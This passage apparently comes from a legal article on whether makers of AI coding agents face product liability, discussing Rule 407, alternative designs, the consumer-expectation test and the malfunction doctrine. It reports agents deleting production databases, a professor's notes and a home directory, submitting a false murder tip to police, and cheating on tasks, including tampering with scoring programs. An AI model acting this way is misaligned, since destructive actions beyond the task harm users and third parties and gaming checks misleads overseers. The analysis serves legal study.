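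PocketOS would have fewer problems with Rule 407 than Lemkin would. Replit made its changes nine months before PocketOS lost its data, so they were not later measures. Railway added its 48-hour delay afterwards, but it would not be a defendant if PocketOS sued only Cursor's maker. In *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004), an employer had modified a road-building machine after it injured a worker. The Third Circuit held that Rule 407 did not exclude evidence of those changes from the worker's suit against the manufacturer, because the evidence would not harm a company that was not a defendant.

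The reach of Rule 407 is uncertain. In a suit against Bumbo, a maker of infant seats, the trial judge used the rule to exclude anything related to a regulator's investigation of a recall, according to the Fifth Circuit. McQuillan (2023) argues in *Limiting Limited Liability* that courts apply the rule inconsistently because it does not define which measures it covers. This uncertainty matters for agents because their makers often release new versions. A maker could invoke the rule for almost any update that followed an accident, even one its engineers had planned months earlier.

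### Is a better model an alternative design?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing test results that a plaintiff might use to compare models. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

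The benchmark's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which is close to what happened to PocketOS. But the benchmark also counts tampering with a scoring program, which may harm nobody, so a plaintiff would do better to use the results for scenarios that resemble the accident than the overall average.

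Small differences between models prove little because the scores are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of that size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Whether a better model counts as an alternative design depends on the defendant. If an agent maker buys its model, the model can be treated as a component. A plaintiff who shows that the product would have worked equally well with a safer model at an acceptable price is then proposing the same product with a better part. A model developer can reply that a competitor's model is a different product, which it has no right to copy and may not know how to reproduce. The competitor's score shows that somebody achieved the result, but the plaintiff would still need evidence that the defendant could have done so, such as a training method that was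 public at the time. The developer's own models are easier to compare. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. However, a newer or larger model may cost more to run than the one the plaintiff used.

Courts have been wary of comparing a product's design with designs from other product categories. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger in a Volkswagen microbus argued that it should have protected her in a crash as well as an ordinary car would. The court compared it only with similar vehicles, because a van's short front end gave it its space. *Linegar v. Armour* (1990) held that a bulletproof vest was not defective for leaving a police officer's sides exposed, because manufacturers may also sell vests that cover less than the most protective version. The maker of a fast, cheap model would rely on both cases. Its argument would be strong if buyers accepted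 a higher error rate in exchange for speed, but weak if nobody had told them about the error rate.

In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) go further than most courts, arguing that a vendor of legal research software should be strictly liable for choosing a generative model when there is a feasible alternative that fabricates nothing. That alternative might only retrieve documents, whereas many lawyers want a tool that also drafts. The equivalent argument against a coding agent would be that it should not run commands at all, and a court would probably treat that as an argument against the whole product category.

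A model that does best on one hazard may do poorly on another. Faisal notes that the rankings changed considerably on prompt injection, where Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest. A maker could argue that switching models would have replaced one danger with another, so the plaintiff would need test results for both. Dates also matter. Gray Swan's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is dated 17 November 2026, so it does not show that Cursor's maker could have bought that model in April.

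### Replaying the task

An agent may take different actions on two runs of the same prompt, because the model generates text partly at random and each word affects what follows. Its test results are therefore less repeatable than those from crash tests of identical cars. A single safe run with a proposed safeguard, or a single harmful run without it, is almost no proof that the safeguard works.

The solution is to repeat the task many times. PocketOS's expert would rebuild the staging environment, put the stray token back in the same file, and replace Railway's interface with a dummy that records deletions without carrying them out. The expert would then run the original task with the same version of the model and harness, first without the proposed safeguard and then with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent sends a deletion that the dummy accepts in 40 of 500 runs without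 the safeguard and 6 of 500 with it. The rate falls from 8% to 1.2%, a reduction of 85%, and given the margin of error, the true reduction is probably between about 65% and 94%. Ten runs would not be enough, because at a rate of 8% there is a 43% chance that none of them would produce a deletion.

Some safeguards can be tested with fewer runs. If the proposal is a gate in the harness, the expert can feed it the exact command from the log and see whether the gate blocks it. But a blocked agent often tries another route, so the test should let the loop continue afterwards. The expert should also record what the agent attempts, not just whether the database survives. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that it can make results misleading.

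Researchers have already run comparisons of this kind. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, ranging from no mention of cheating to a detailed list of forbidden methods. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but four models cheated more. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the 1,518 runs are enough to support the overall drop but too few to establish that the instructions backfired on a particular model.

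In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang tested a control outside the model. He told five models to cheat, and applying a fixed policy to their tool calls reduced successful cheating by about 79%. Dang works for Cogent, which published the test, and models ordered to cheat may not behave like ones that overreach by accident. A court would want the same experiment run on the plaintiff's own task.

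The larger difficulty is obtaining the version of the software that caused the accident. Developers update models and eventually withdraw them, and a test on a newer model may reflect fixes made since the accident. PocketOS would need the harness from Cursor's maker, the model from Anthropic and details of the interface from Railway. Under federal procedure, a party can ask to test an opponent's electronic information and can subpoena outsiders, but a plaintiff should demand preservation at once because the original version may no longer be available when an expert is ready to test it.

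### Logs and the maker's own records

A replay starts from the log, which also shows what the user authorized. In a case Yao describes, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The log of such a session would show whether anyone had approved the payment or seen a warning. PocketOS's log would show whether a person clicked "approve" before the deletion, a detail missing from Crane's account.

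The maker often controls the record of what the agent did and decides what goes into it. Yao proposes requiring makers to keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If a log is missing, or the maker has designed it selectively or to serve its own interests, Yao would treat that as evidence of a defective design. The same failure could also justify an inference against whoever controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to that party.

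Treating a poor log as a defect is a weak argument because a plaintiff must connect the defect to the harm, and a better log would not have stopped the deletion. A missing record usually only prevents the plaintiff from proving what happened. Letting jurors infer that the missing record was unfavourable to the maker is more promising, but existing law doesn't go that far. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if a party had a duty to keep it and intended to deprive the other side of it. The rule does not cover information that the maker never recorded. Shifting the burden of proof would fill that gap without treating the log as the cause of the loss, and the European Union's new directive has a related rule on disclosure. A court should still allow for legitimate reasons to record less, since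 complete logs of coding sessions can contain passwords and customers' data.

Internal documents may matter more than the log. If they show that the maker tested a gate and shelved it, the plaintiff can use them to prove that the gate was feasible. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) argues that the AI companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence of foreseeability, and predicts that their lawyers will push for less candour.

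### State of the art and industry custom

A maker can argue in its defence that no safer design was possible when it supplied the product. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence, but courts disagree about what "state of the art" means. Some take it to mean what the industry was doing at the time, and others the best that existing knowledge allowed. The difference is large in a young industry, where a precaution may be available before anyone has adopted it.

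The defence's effect also varies by state. In New Jersey, it can end the case. Twerski and Henderson quote a decision that the jury need not weigh the plaintiff's design if the defendant shows that no practical and technically feasible alternative existed. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, by contrast, a maker whose product was the safest on the market can still lose if the plaintiff proves that it could have adopted a safer design at the time.

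The defence is stronger against claims about a model's trained behaviour than against claims about ordinary software controls. Because resistance to prompt injection improved so much between February and July 2026, a company that sold an agent in February might have a good defence to a claim that the model should have resisted an attack. It would have no such defence to a claim that the harness should have required confirmation before sending money, because confirmation prompts are decades old.

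Custom is weaker evidence than the state of the art, since a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tug operators had not adopted them. California's supreme court took a similar view of strict liability in *Kim*, holding that a design can be defective even if its safety features exactly match those of competing products (Lewis Brisbois, *Daily Blast*, 2018).

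The court nevertheless upheld the verdict for Toyota. Jurors had heard at trial that no manufacturer then fitted stability control as standard in pickups. Evidence of industry custom may help a jury weigh the costs and benefits of an alternative design, but a manufacturer cannot use it to excuse a design by showing that it behaved reasonably. Cursor's maker could point out that its rivals also let users turn off approval prompts to show how much the prompts slow people down, but not to argue that it was entitled to follow common practice.

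## The consumer-expectation test applied to an agent

PocketOS could avoid most of this proof if the court let it use the consumer-expectation test. Under that test, a plaintiff can win without proposing an alternative design and usually without an expert. In California, the maker may not respond with expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits. Because the test is so favourable to plaintiffs, California's courts have limited when it applies.

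### From section 402A to *Soule*

The consumer-expectation test comes from comment i to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a product is "unreasonably dangerous" if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with the "ordinary knowledge common to the community" would expect. The drafters wanted to protect sellers of products like sugar, butter and liquor, whose health risks everybody knows.

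California's courts turned this protection for sellers into a way for plaintiffs to win. The Supreme Court of California recounts the history in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson* (1972), a metal fastener in a bread van broke in a collision, and the trays slid forward and pushed the driver through the windshield. The court dropped the words "unreasonably dangerous" because the phrase made plaintiffs prove an unreasonable danger on top of a defect. In *Barker*, the 1978 high-lift loader case, the court made consumer expectations a minimum standard. A design that falls below them is defective, and one that meets them can still fail the risk-utility test. The court linked the minimum to warranty law, under which a maker implies, by selling a product, that it will do its job safely.

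Some lower courts applied the test generously. In *Akers v. Kelly* (1985), a worker was injured when a dockboard, a spring-loaded plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart hours after a forklift had struck it. Few jurors have ever used a dockboard, but the court thought they could still conclude, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that."

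In *Soule*, the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer-expectation test to cases where the "everyday experience" of a product's users supports a conclusion that the design fell below minimum safety. One of the court's examples was a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, which ordinary drivers know should not happen. In Terri Soule's case, another car hit her Camaro near the left front wheel, which broke free and crushed the floor upwards, badly breaking her ankles. The court held that the trial judge should not have offered the jury the test, because ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision. Soule kept her $1.65 million jury award because the mistake had not affected the verdict.

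The judge therefore has to decide first whether the test can apply. Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the California jury instruction with its official notes, adds that the judge may leave that question to the jury in borderline cases.

### Which states keep the test

A few states rely mainly on the consumer-expectation test. Oregon's legislature told its courts to follow the comments to section 402A, and the Kansas Supreme Court kept the test in *Delaney v. Deere* (2000), refusing to require an alternative design. Florida's supreme court returned to it in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). More states keep the test alongside risk-utility. California and Pennsylvania let a plaintiff prove a defect either way, and Illinois treats expectations as one factor when the jury also has evidence of risks and benefits. Peck's *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* (2022) counts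 Massachusetts among the states that have adopted risk-utility.

Arizona also uses both tests, but its supreme court made it harder for plaintiffs to reach them on 7 July 2026. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Arizona Supreme Court Reaffirms Two-Part Framework for Strict Product Liability* explains that under *Maywald v. Toyota*, a plaintiff must prove that the maker sold the product in a defective condition before either test can help decide whether the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. According to JSH's *Maywald v. Toyota Motor Corp., No. CV-25-0009-PR*, the court held that the Maywalds' vehicle was not defective for lacking a lane-departure warning, because a vehicle without one is still safe for its ordinary use. The court added that risk-benefit would have been the right test for such a claim.

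An agent maker in Arizona would make the same argument about a missing confirmation gate. The comparison is imperfect because a lane-departure warning helps a person who is driving, while a coding agent carries out the task itself. An agent that deletes the wrong files has failed at its ordinary use, even if someone considers the gate an extra.

### A law professor's notes

Claude deleted William Baude's law notes during a page-renumbering job while he was at lunch. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude reported the deletion before he had noticed it. It told him that it had deleted his final syllabus for fall 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder, and that nothing had been restored. It asked whether he could recover the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Claude hadn't finished the renumbering either, having found one wrong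 page reference and left it uncorrected.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* put Claude's apology in its headline, including an admission of "my own carelessness". The admission is no better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, but Baude would not need it because he could show a jury what he had asked for and which files disappeared.

Because Baude got everything back, he has little to sue over. If Dropbox had kept no earlier versions, he could argue that anybody who asks a program to change page numbers expects it to leave other documents alone. People have edited documents on computers for decades, and jurors would not need to know how a language model works to agree with him.

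The strongest authority against a plaintiff who relies on this test is the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). Mallory Harcourt had owned a Tesla Model X for four days when she left the key fob inside it with a door open. Her two-and-a-half-year-old son climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. At trial she relied on consumer expectations alone. The court accepted that Americans may well expect a two-year-old to be unable to start a car, but found this insufficient because nearly every injury is unexpected, so nearly every product would fail the test. Harcourt had not clearly identified a common safety feature that the car lacked, and the accident involved an unusual misuse of what she conceded was "not a normal car".

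Baude could distinguish his case on the first two points, since he was using Claude for the kind of work people buy it for and no toddler was involved. He could also name a missing feature, the recycle bin. The California Court of Appeal contrasted Harcourt's claim with *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), in which a passenger fell from a bus seat that had no grab bar within reach. Photographs of the interior and her own testimony were enough to get that case to a jury. The recycle bin is about as familiar to computer users as a grab bar is to bus passengers. Most people have deleted a document by mistake and recovered it from the bin, but a file that an agent deletes with a typed command usually never goes there.

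The test is still hard to apply because an AI agent is not a normal computer program, just as the Model X was not a normal car. Some facts are also missing. Cross notes that nobody has disclosed which Claude model or interface Baude used, so it isn't clear whether he had approved deletions in advance or seen a screen explaining what Claude could do to his files. If he saw no such screen, a judge should probably let a jury decide the claim, because leaving unrelated documents alone is close to the least a customer could expect of a program that edits documents.

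### A developer who switched off approvals

Suppose a professional developer starts a coding agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, asks it to back up a project, and loses her whole home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar accident, in which Claude mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

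The plaintiff's first problem is that jurors may know nothing about coding agents. In *Soule*, the court barred experts from testifying about consumer expectations where jurors share the relevant experience. In a footnote, it made an exception for products with a limited group of users whose expectations lie outside ordinary experience. An expert could therefore tell the jury what developers expect of a coding agent. The plaintiff would then lose part of the test's advantage, because the defendant would call an expert too.

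The maker could not easily dismiss her choice to bypass the prompts as misuse, because the test covers foreseeable use and many developers do the same. But the fact that many do it doesn't show what they expect from the agent. Some may bypass the prompts because they trust it, and others because they have accepted the risk.

Her own knowledge would hurt her case more. She knows that models make mistakes and that a deletion command can't be undone, and she turned off the step that would have shown her the command. She could reasonably expect some damage inside the project, such as an overwritten file. She has a better argument that she did not expect the agent to leave the project folder, just as a driver who disconnects the seat-belt chime still expects the brakes to work. Much would depend on how the maker described the mode. If the maker said only that the agent would edit project files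 without asking, that implies a boundary, but not if the maker said the agent could do anything the user can do. Claude Code's command-line option for skipping permissions has the word "dangerously" in its name.

She would probably lose under this test in all but the most extreme cases. Under risk-utility she could argue that the harness should have refused to delete a home folder in any mode, and her low expectations would matter much less. (Her decision to switch off approvals might still reduce her damages.)

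### Advertising, defaults, warnings and publicity

Consumers learn much of what they expect from the maker. Peck gives the example of Tesla, which sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving Capability" but told buyers to stay attentive with their hands on the wheel. He argues that such a disclaimer contradicts the promise used to sell the car, and that a court may or should disregard it, especially if a salesman has demonstrated driving with no hands. Agent makers are in a similar position when they advertise agents that work unattended but advise customers to review each command. Baude's lunch break was the kind of use that such advertising encourages.

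The standard is what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect, so a company's public statements about its product count for more than any one customer's beliefs. In *Rosburg v. Minnesota Mining* (1986), a woman testified that she had expected her breast implants to last a lifetime without leaking. She lost because her own surgeon and a defence expert both said that failures were to be expected. PocketOS would do better to rely on Cursor's published promise of "Destructive Guardrails" than on Crane's personal confidence in the product.

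Customers can also infer from a default setting what the maker considers safe for ordinary use. If Baude left Claude's settings unchanged, he could say he relied on the maker's judgment, whereas the developer replaced that judgment with her own.

*Harcourt* makes the argument from defaults harder. The Model X had an optional feature that required a four-digit PIN to drive. Harcourt had not read the manual, did not know about the feature, and testified that she would have turned it on. The California Court of Appeal cited the feature as one reason that ordinary assumptions about cars might not apply to hers. This reasoning could reward a maker for complexity, because every permission mode, sandbox and reviewing model makes an agent less like familiar software and makes it easier to argue that consumers have no settled expectations about it. The court would have done better to distinguish safeguards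 a buyer knows about from those she doesn't, since an unknown option can't have changed what she expected.

Warnings lower expectations only for the danger they describe. A notice that an AI "can make mistakes" prepares a reader for a wrong page number, but hardly for a missing syllabus. Peck suggests that makers of connected devices may also have to warn users at specific moments instead of relying on boilerplate. An agent's warning is most useful just before a deletion, and a warning that holds the deletion until the user responds is a confirmation gate.

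Publicity can have the same effect as a warning. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), a woman had developed toxic shock syndrome from tampons in February 1980, before the risk was generally known. The court held that she had every right to expect that a product that seemed so harmless would not make her seriously ill. A woman who developed the same illness a few years later, after the risk had been publicized, might have had a weaker claim.

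AI agents may be undergoing a similar change. By November 2026 the press had covered the Replit, PocketOS and Opus 5 deletions and the loss of 48,000 files from a stock-options project. Developers read those stories, and the hypothetical developer could not easily claim that she had never heard of an agent deleting the wrong thing. Law professors are less likely to have read them. Baude published his own experience as a warning, presumably because he thought other users did not know of the risk. Comment i requires knowledge common to the community, and stories in the technology press have not made this risk nearly as widely known as the risks of butter.

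### Objections to the test, and the replies

General Motors asked the court in *Soule* to abolish the consumer-expectation test. It argued that the test defies definition, depends on unstable and often unreasonable opinions, and assumes that consumers know how safe a complex product can be. It also argued that a jury looking at one accident will ignore other customers' competing wishes, and that the test leaves out the weighing of risks and benefits that any design depends on. The point about competing wishes applies well to agents. Baude would have wanted Claude to stop before deleting anything, while a developer clearing out thousands of temporary files wants no interruption. The Supreme Court of California replied that consumers do have some legitimate expectations of minimum safety, and that the test is workable if judges confine it to those expectations.

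That reply leaves a problem for new technology, because people may not yet have expectations about it. But expectations can form within a few years. In *Bresnahan v. Chrysler* (1995), a California appeals court allowed the test in an air-bag case because air bags had become commonplace. Expectations about agents will probably form unevenly. Most users already have a view about whether a program should delete unrelated files, but few have one about how an agent should treat a credential it finds in a stray file. PocketOS would therefore have more trouble using the test than Baude would.

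Peck expects connected products to revive the consumer-expectation test. He says consumers expect the maker of a connected product to keep fixing problems after the sale because it collects data from the product, sends updates and usually keeps ownership of the software. He also thinks the alternative-design requirement will have a "short shelf life", since an injured person can't reasonably be asked to examine and improve millions of lines of code. In his view, an ordinary consumer can still expect an autonomous car to obey the rules of the road. By analogy, an ordinary user can expect an agent to do its task and leave everything else alone.

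Peck's point about continuing control fits agents well, since they run partly on their makers' servers. His argument about code is weaker, because an expert can test a proposed confirmation gate without reading the maker's code. Courts have not moved in the direction he predicted. In 2026, the courts in *Harcourt* and *Maywald* declined to apply the consumer-expectation test to safety technology in modern cars. Two cases in two states do not refute a long-range prediction, and neither involved a product that acted without a person at the controls.

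Geistfeld, by contrast, maintains in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 casebook, that most courts have built risk-utility analysis into the consumer-expectation framework. He calls the result "strict products liability 2.0". On this view, a consumer may reasonably expect the safeguards that are worth their cost, even if she has never heard of them. Connecticut's supreme court took this approach in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic* (1997), where it directed jurors to weigh a product's risks and utility and then decide whether a reasonable consumer would consider the product unreasonably dangerous. The court later renamed this approach the risk-utility test.

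Combining the tests removes the difficulty with new technology. Baude could expect a cheap check before Claude deleted his syllabus, without anyone having to find out whether law professors had formed views about agents. Publicity would also matter less, since a safeguard is still worth its cost after newspapers report accidents. But the plaintiff would lose the older test's advantage, because Baude would again need evidence of what the check costs and how often it would interrupt people, and probably an expert to provide it.

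Another old objection to the test is that it excuses obvious dangers. If everybody came to know that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, an agent that did so would meet expectations, and its maker could cite earlier failures to defend the latest one. Under *Barker*, a plaintiff can avoid this problem by using the risk-benefit test instead. Harcourt had given up that option, and the trial judge who dismissed her claim remarked that she might be right that the car was defective. A plaintiff harmed by an agent should plead both tests wherever state law allows. In a state that relied on consumer expectations alone, the objection would still largely hold, and the plaintiff might have to sue for negligence instead.

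### People who never chose the agent

Agents also harm people who have no expectations of the product because they never bought or used it. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* describes incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, many of them involving government websites. In one, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia Police Department. The police had not chosen to deal with an AI agent, and anyone they came to suspect because of such a tip would not have chosen to either.

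Section 402A refers to harm to a "user or consumer", and its drafters took no position on whether it covers anyone else. California's supreme court let bystanders sue in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after an allegedly defective car swerved into oncoming traffic. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product and choose a different one. But letting bystanders sue does not settle whose expectations determine whether a product is defective.

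One solution is to ask what an ordinary user would expect the product to do to other people. This works when users and bystanders want the same thing. Drivers expect their brakes to protect pedestrians, and hardly anyone who lets an agent use a website expects it to invent evidence about a murder.

The consumer-expectation test fails when the user benefits from the danger. A hurried customer might accept an agent that tries any password it finds, but the owner of the server it enters would not. In the attack on Hugging Face, an extreme case, the agents' only users were at OpenAI, which had set them a hacking test. Those users' expectations would be a strange measure of the safety Hugging Face was entitled to. Ramakrishnan criticizes product liability for this focus on consumers. His own proposal for negligence law refers to "legitimate expectations of safe performance" without tying them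 to a buyer, and the European Union's new directive similarly bases its test on the safety a person is entitled to expect.

American courts could read "consumer" just as broadly, but a bystander would be unwise to rely on their doing so. The risk-utility test is the safer basis for a claim because it does not depend on what the agent's users expected or were willing to tolerate.

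## Inferring a defect from the agent's behaviour alone

A plaintiff who uses the risk-utility test usually has to name a missing safeguard and prove that it was worth having. The malfunction doctrine can remove that burden by letting a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of the specific flaw. If an agent wiped a database, the plaintiff would rely on the deletion, the log, and the lack of a better explanation.

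### What the plaintiff must show

The doctrine grew out of the negligence rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and hit a man in the street. He had no way to find out what had happened upstairs, so the court let the jury infer negligence from the fall. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a jury may draw this inference when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence and the evidence sufficiently eliminates other responsible causes.

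Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)* adapts the rule to products. A jury may infer that a defect existed at the time of sale and caused the harm if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (Porter, 2026), a Third Circuit opinion of 31 August, explains that the plaintiff need not exclude every other cause with certainty but must show that a defect attributable to the maker was the most likely cause. The evidence can include the malfunction itself, similar accidents, and an expert's view of the possible causes.

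PocketOS would therefore have to discount the other ways its database might have disappeared, such as an employee approving the command or an attacker planting an instruction. Railway's lack of an undo period made the loss worse, but PocketOS would not have to show that Railway was blameless, because the word "solely" in section 3 allows for a second cause.

The plaintiff needs no alternative design under section 3 because it covers a different kind of failure than section 2(b). Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, explains that section 2(b) addresses disputes over how safe a product should be, which a jury cannot settle without a second design for comparison. Section 3 covers products that fall below any acceptable minimum, such as a plane whose wings come off. An early draft limited section 3 to manufacturing defects, but the drafters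 later extended it to design defects, and Henderson, Patterson and colleagues (1997), in *Restatement Third, Torts*, confirm that the final text has no such limit. The extension matters for agents because their flaws will nearly always be in the design. However, Green suspects that few products have designs bad enough to qualify.

### Limits on the inference

Millentine Coates said the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off for no reason in 2016 and sent her into a hillside. The airbag computer had recorded neither the deployment nor the crash. Her expert recommended taking the computer apart, but nobody did. The Third Circuit, predicting how the Virgin Islands' supreme court would rule, held that section 3 is unavailable when the plaintiff can still inspect the product. Coates argued that the missing data was as bad as a destroyed product, but the court disagreed because she still had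 the car and the computer. Porter acknowledges that courts are split on this point.

An agent usually still exists after it causes an accident. If the maker still ran the same version, a court that followed *Coates* would probably expect the plaintiff to replay the task before asking the court to infer a defect. If the maker had withdrawn the model, the plaintiff would have lost the product through no fault of her own and should be able to rely on section 3. The case is harder if the model's weights still exist but an expert can learn almost nothing from them. In *Coates*, a plaintiff who was "theoretically capable" of proving a defect directly could not rely on an inference. A court that applied those words strictly to such a model would be asking for proof that nobody could supply.

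Coates would have lost anyway. Her car was 14 years old and had been through three owners and several accidents and repairs, so the fault could have developed long after Ford sold it. Software does not wear out like this. Porter also reasons that inferring a product defect is more speculative than inferring negligence from a falling barrel, because the product has left its maker's control. In this respect, an agent that runs on its maker's servers is more like the barrel than the car. The maker would instead blame the customer's own rules, permission settings and connected tools, which are the nearest equivalent to repairs.

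Some judges think section 3 is too generous as written. Hecht, in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway* (2004), a Texas case about a pickup that caught fire, called it "res ipsa – lite". He objected that section 3 requires only that defects ordinarily cause such incidents, while res ipsa loquitur requires that such incidents ordinarily don't happen without negligence. The difference could decide an agent case, because defects cause agents to delete files, but so do vague instructions and users who name the wrong folder. On Hecht's view, a plaintiff would need evidence that agents rarely delete live data unless they are defective.

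Cases about complex machines have gone both ways. Beglinger (2019) describes a patient who suffered lasting injuries after surgeons had to abandon a da Vinci surgical robot partway through an operation and finish with ordinary instruments. He sued under the malfunction doctrine and lost, largely because he had no expert to connect the robot's failure to a defect and to his injuries. Ida St. John had more success with her claim that a Toyota Camry accelerated by itself. Claims Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013) reports that the judge dismissed her manufacturing-defect and negligence claims but let the design-defect claim go to a jury, even though her experts could not identify the exact software fault. Both cases suggest that a plaintiff who relies on the doctrine still needs an expert, even though the plaintiff does not have to identify the specific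 flaw.

Courts may also refuse to infer a defect when people already know the product can fail in that way. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) reports a ruling on that ground. This reasoning would help an agent maker most against complaints about faulty code, since users know that coding agents sometimes write bugs.

### Geistfeld's perfection tax

In a July 2026 article, Geistfeld argues that the *Restatement (Third)*'s idea of a malfunction could punish AI companies for adding safeguards. His argument runs as follows:

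1. Because nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, the *Restatement (Third)* treats a malfunction, like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from the maker's intent.
2. That works for physical goods because their makers intend specific responses to specific triggers. If an airbag opens under exactly the conditions its maker specified and a passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned.
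3. Developers usually write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or, for a coding agent, "do not delete production data". What the developer intends is the safe outcome itself.
4. Every harm that the measure was supposed to prevent is then a departure from intent, and so a malfunction, however careful the developer was.
5. The developer is strictly liable for each failure of a safeguard it chose to add. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

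Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies' agents each delete 100 databases a year, and each deletion causes $40,000 of harm. One company adds a rule against deleting production data, and its agent's deletions fall to 20. The rule prevents $3.2 million of harm, but the company now owes $800,000 under the malfunction doctrine for the deletions that still break the rule. The other company owes nothing under that doctrine, because its agent never departed from any stated goal. Its victims could still sue under the risk-utility test, and the first company's rule would be good evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The second company would therefore have less of an advantage than it would under the malfunction doctrine alone.

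The argument also applies to some safeguards better than others. A line in a system prompt is a goal, and so is most of what a developer tries to train into a model. A confirmation gate that stops a listed set of commands is more like an airbag, because it has a defined trigger and response. If the agent deletes a database through a command that is not on the list, the gate has worked as designed, and the plaintiff has to argue that the list was too short. The liability burden would fall mainly on safeguards that work through the model, and a maker could reduce it by describing its other safeguards more precisely than a promise of "Destructive Guardrails" does.

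It is uncertain whether courts would impose this liability at all. Section 3 does not mention the maker's intent, although a Virgin Islands court that Porter quotes described the section as covering products that fail in their "manifestly intended function". At least one court has narrowed the doctrine, in *Coates*.

Geistfeld would avoid the tax by returning to what he takes to be the original meaning of section 402A, building on Green's history of it. Green argues that the section's drafters did not sort defects by type. To them, a gun that went off in its owner's hand with nobody touching the trigger was defective, whatever the source of the fault. They took this idea from warranty law. Geistfeld describes the result as a "tort warranty" that the maker cannot disclaim and that a customer can enforce without having bought directly from the maker. Under it, an agent malfunctions if it performs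 more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning of its inherent dangers. Consumers who know that no safeguard is perfect expect some failures, so a single failure does not prove a malfunction.

This is still strict liability, but it is much narrower than some scholars want. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld criticizes the view that, because AI's decisions are too opaque for victims to prove fault, companies selling it should pay for every injury it causes.

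The weak point is the reliance on what informed consumers expect. Gregory Keating raised this problem in a 2022 Jotwell review of an earlier article by Geistfeld. He found the history persuasive, but pointed out that well-informed consumers want different amounts of safety, so their expectations may only reproduce the disagreement that a court has to settle. This objection is strongest where a design involves a tradeoff, such as how often an agent should stop for approval, and weaker where nearly every user expects the same thing.

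### Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction

Ramakrishnan would instead put a malfunction rule into negligence law, where it would also cover agents that have not been sold. A plaintiff who showed that a model had malfunctioned would be entitled to have a jury decide whether the developer was careless, even without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for her but would not have to. He also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

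He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. A model malfunctions under the first if it acts much as a person might and the act would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, as with a crime or an intentional tort. It malfunctions under the second if it violates a clear or concrete safety expectation of its user or third parties. Both are meant to improve on the older form of res ipsa loquitur, which depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, because control is weak evidence of whether a developer was careless in training a model.

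He justifies this by arguing that such behaviour is strong evidence of negligence. If a model does something flagrantly wrong, the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the tendency or knew about it and released the model anyway. That inference is reasonable for behaviour a developer could have found by testing, but weaker for something that happens once in ten million sessions.

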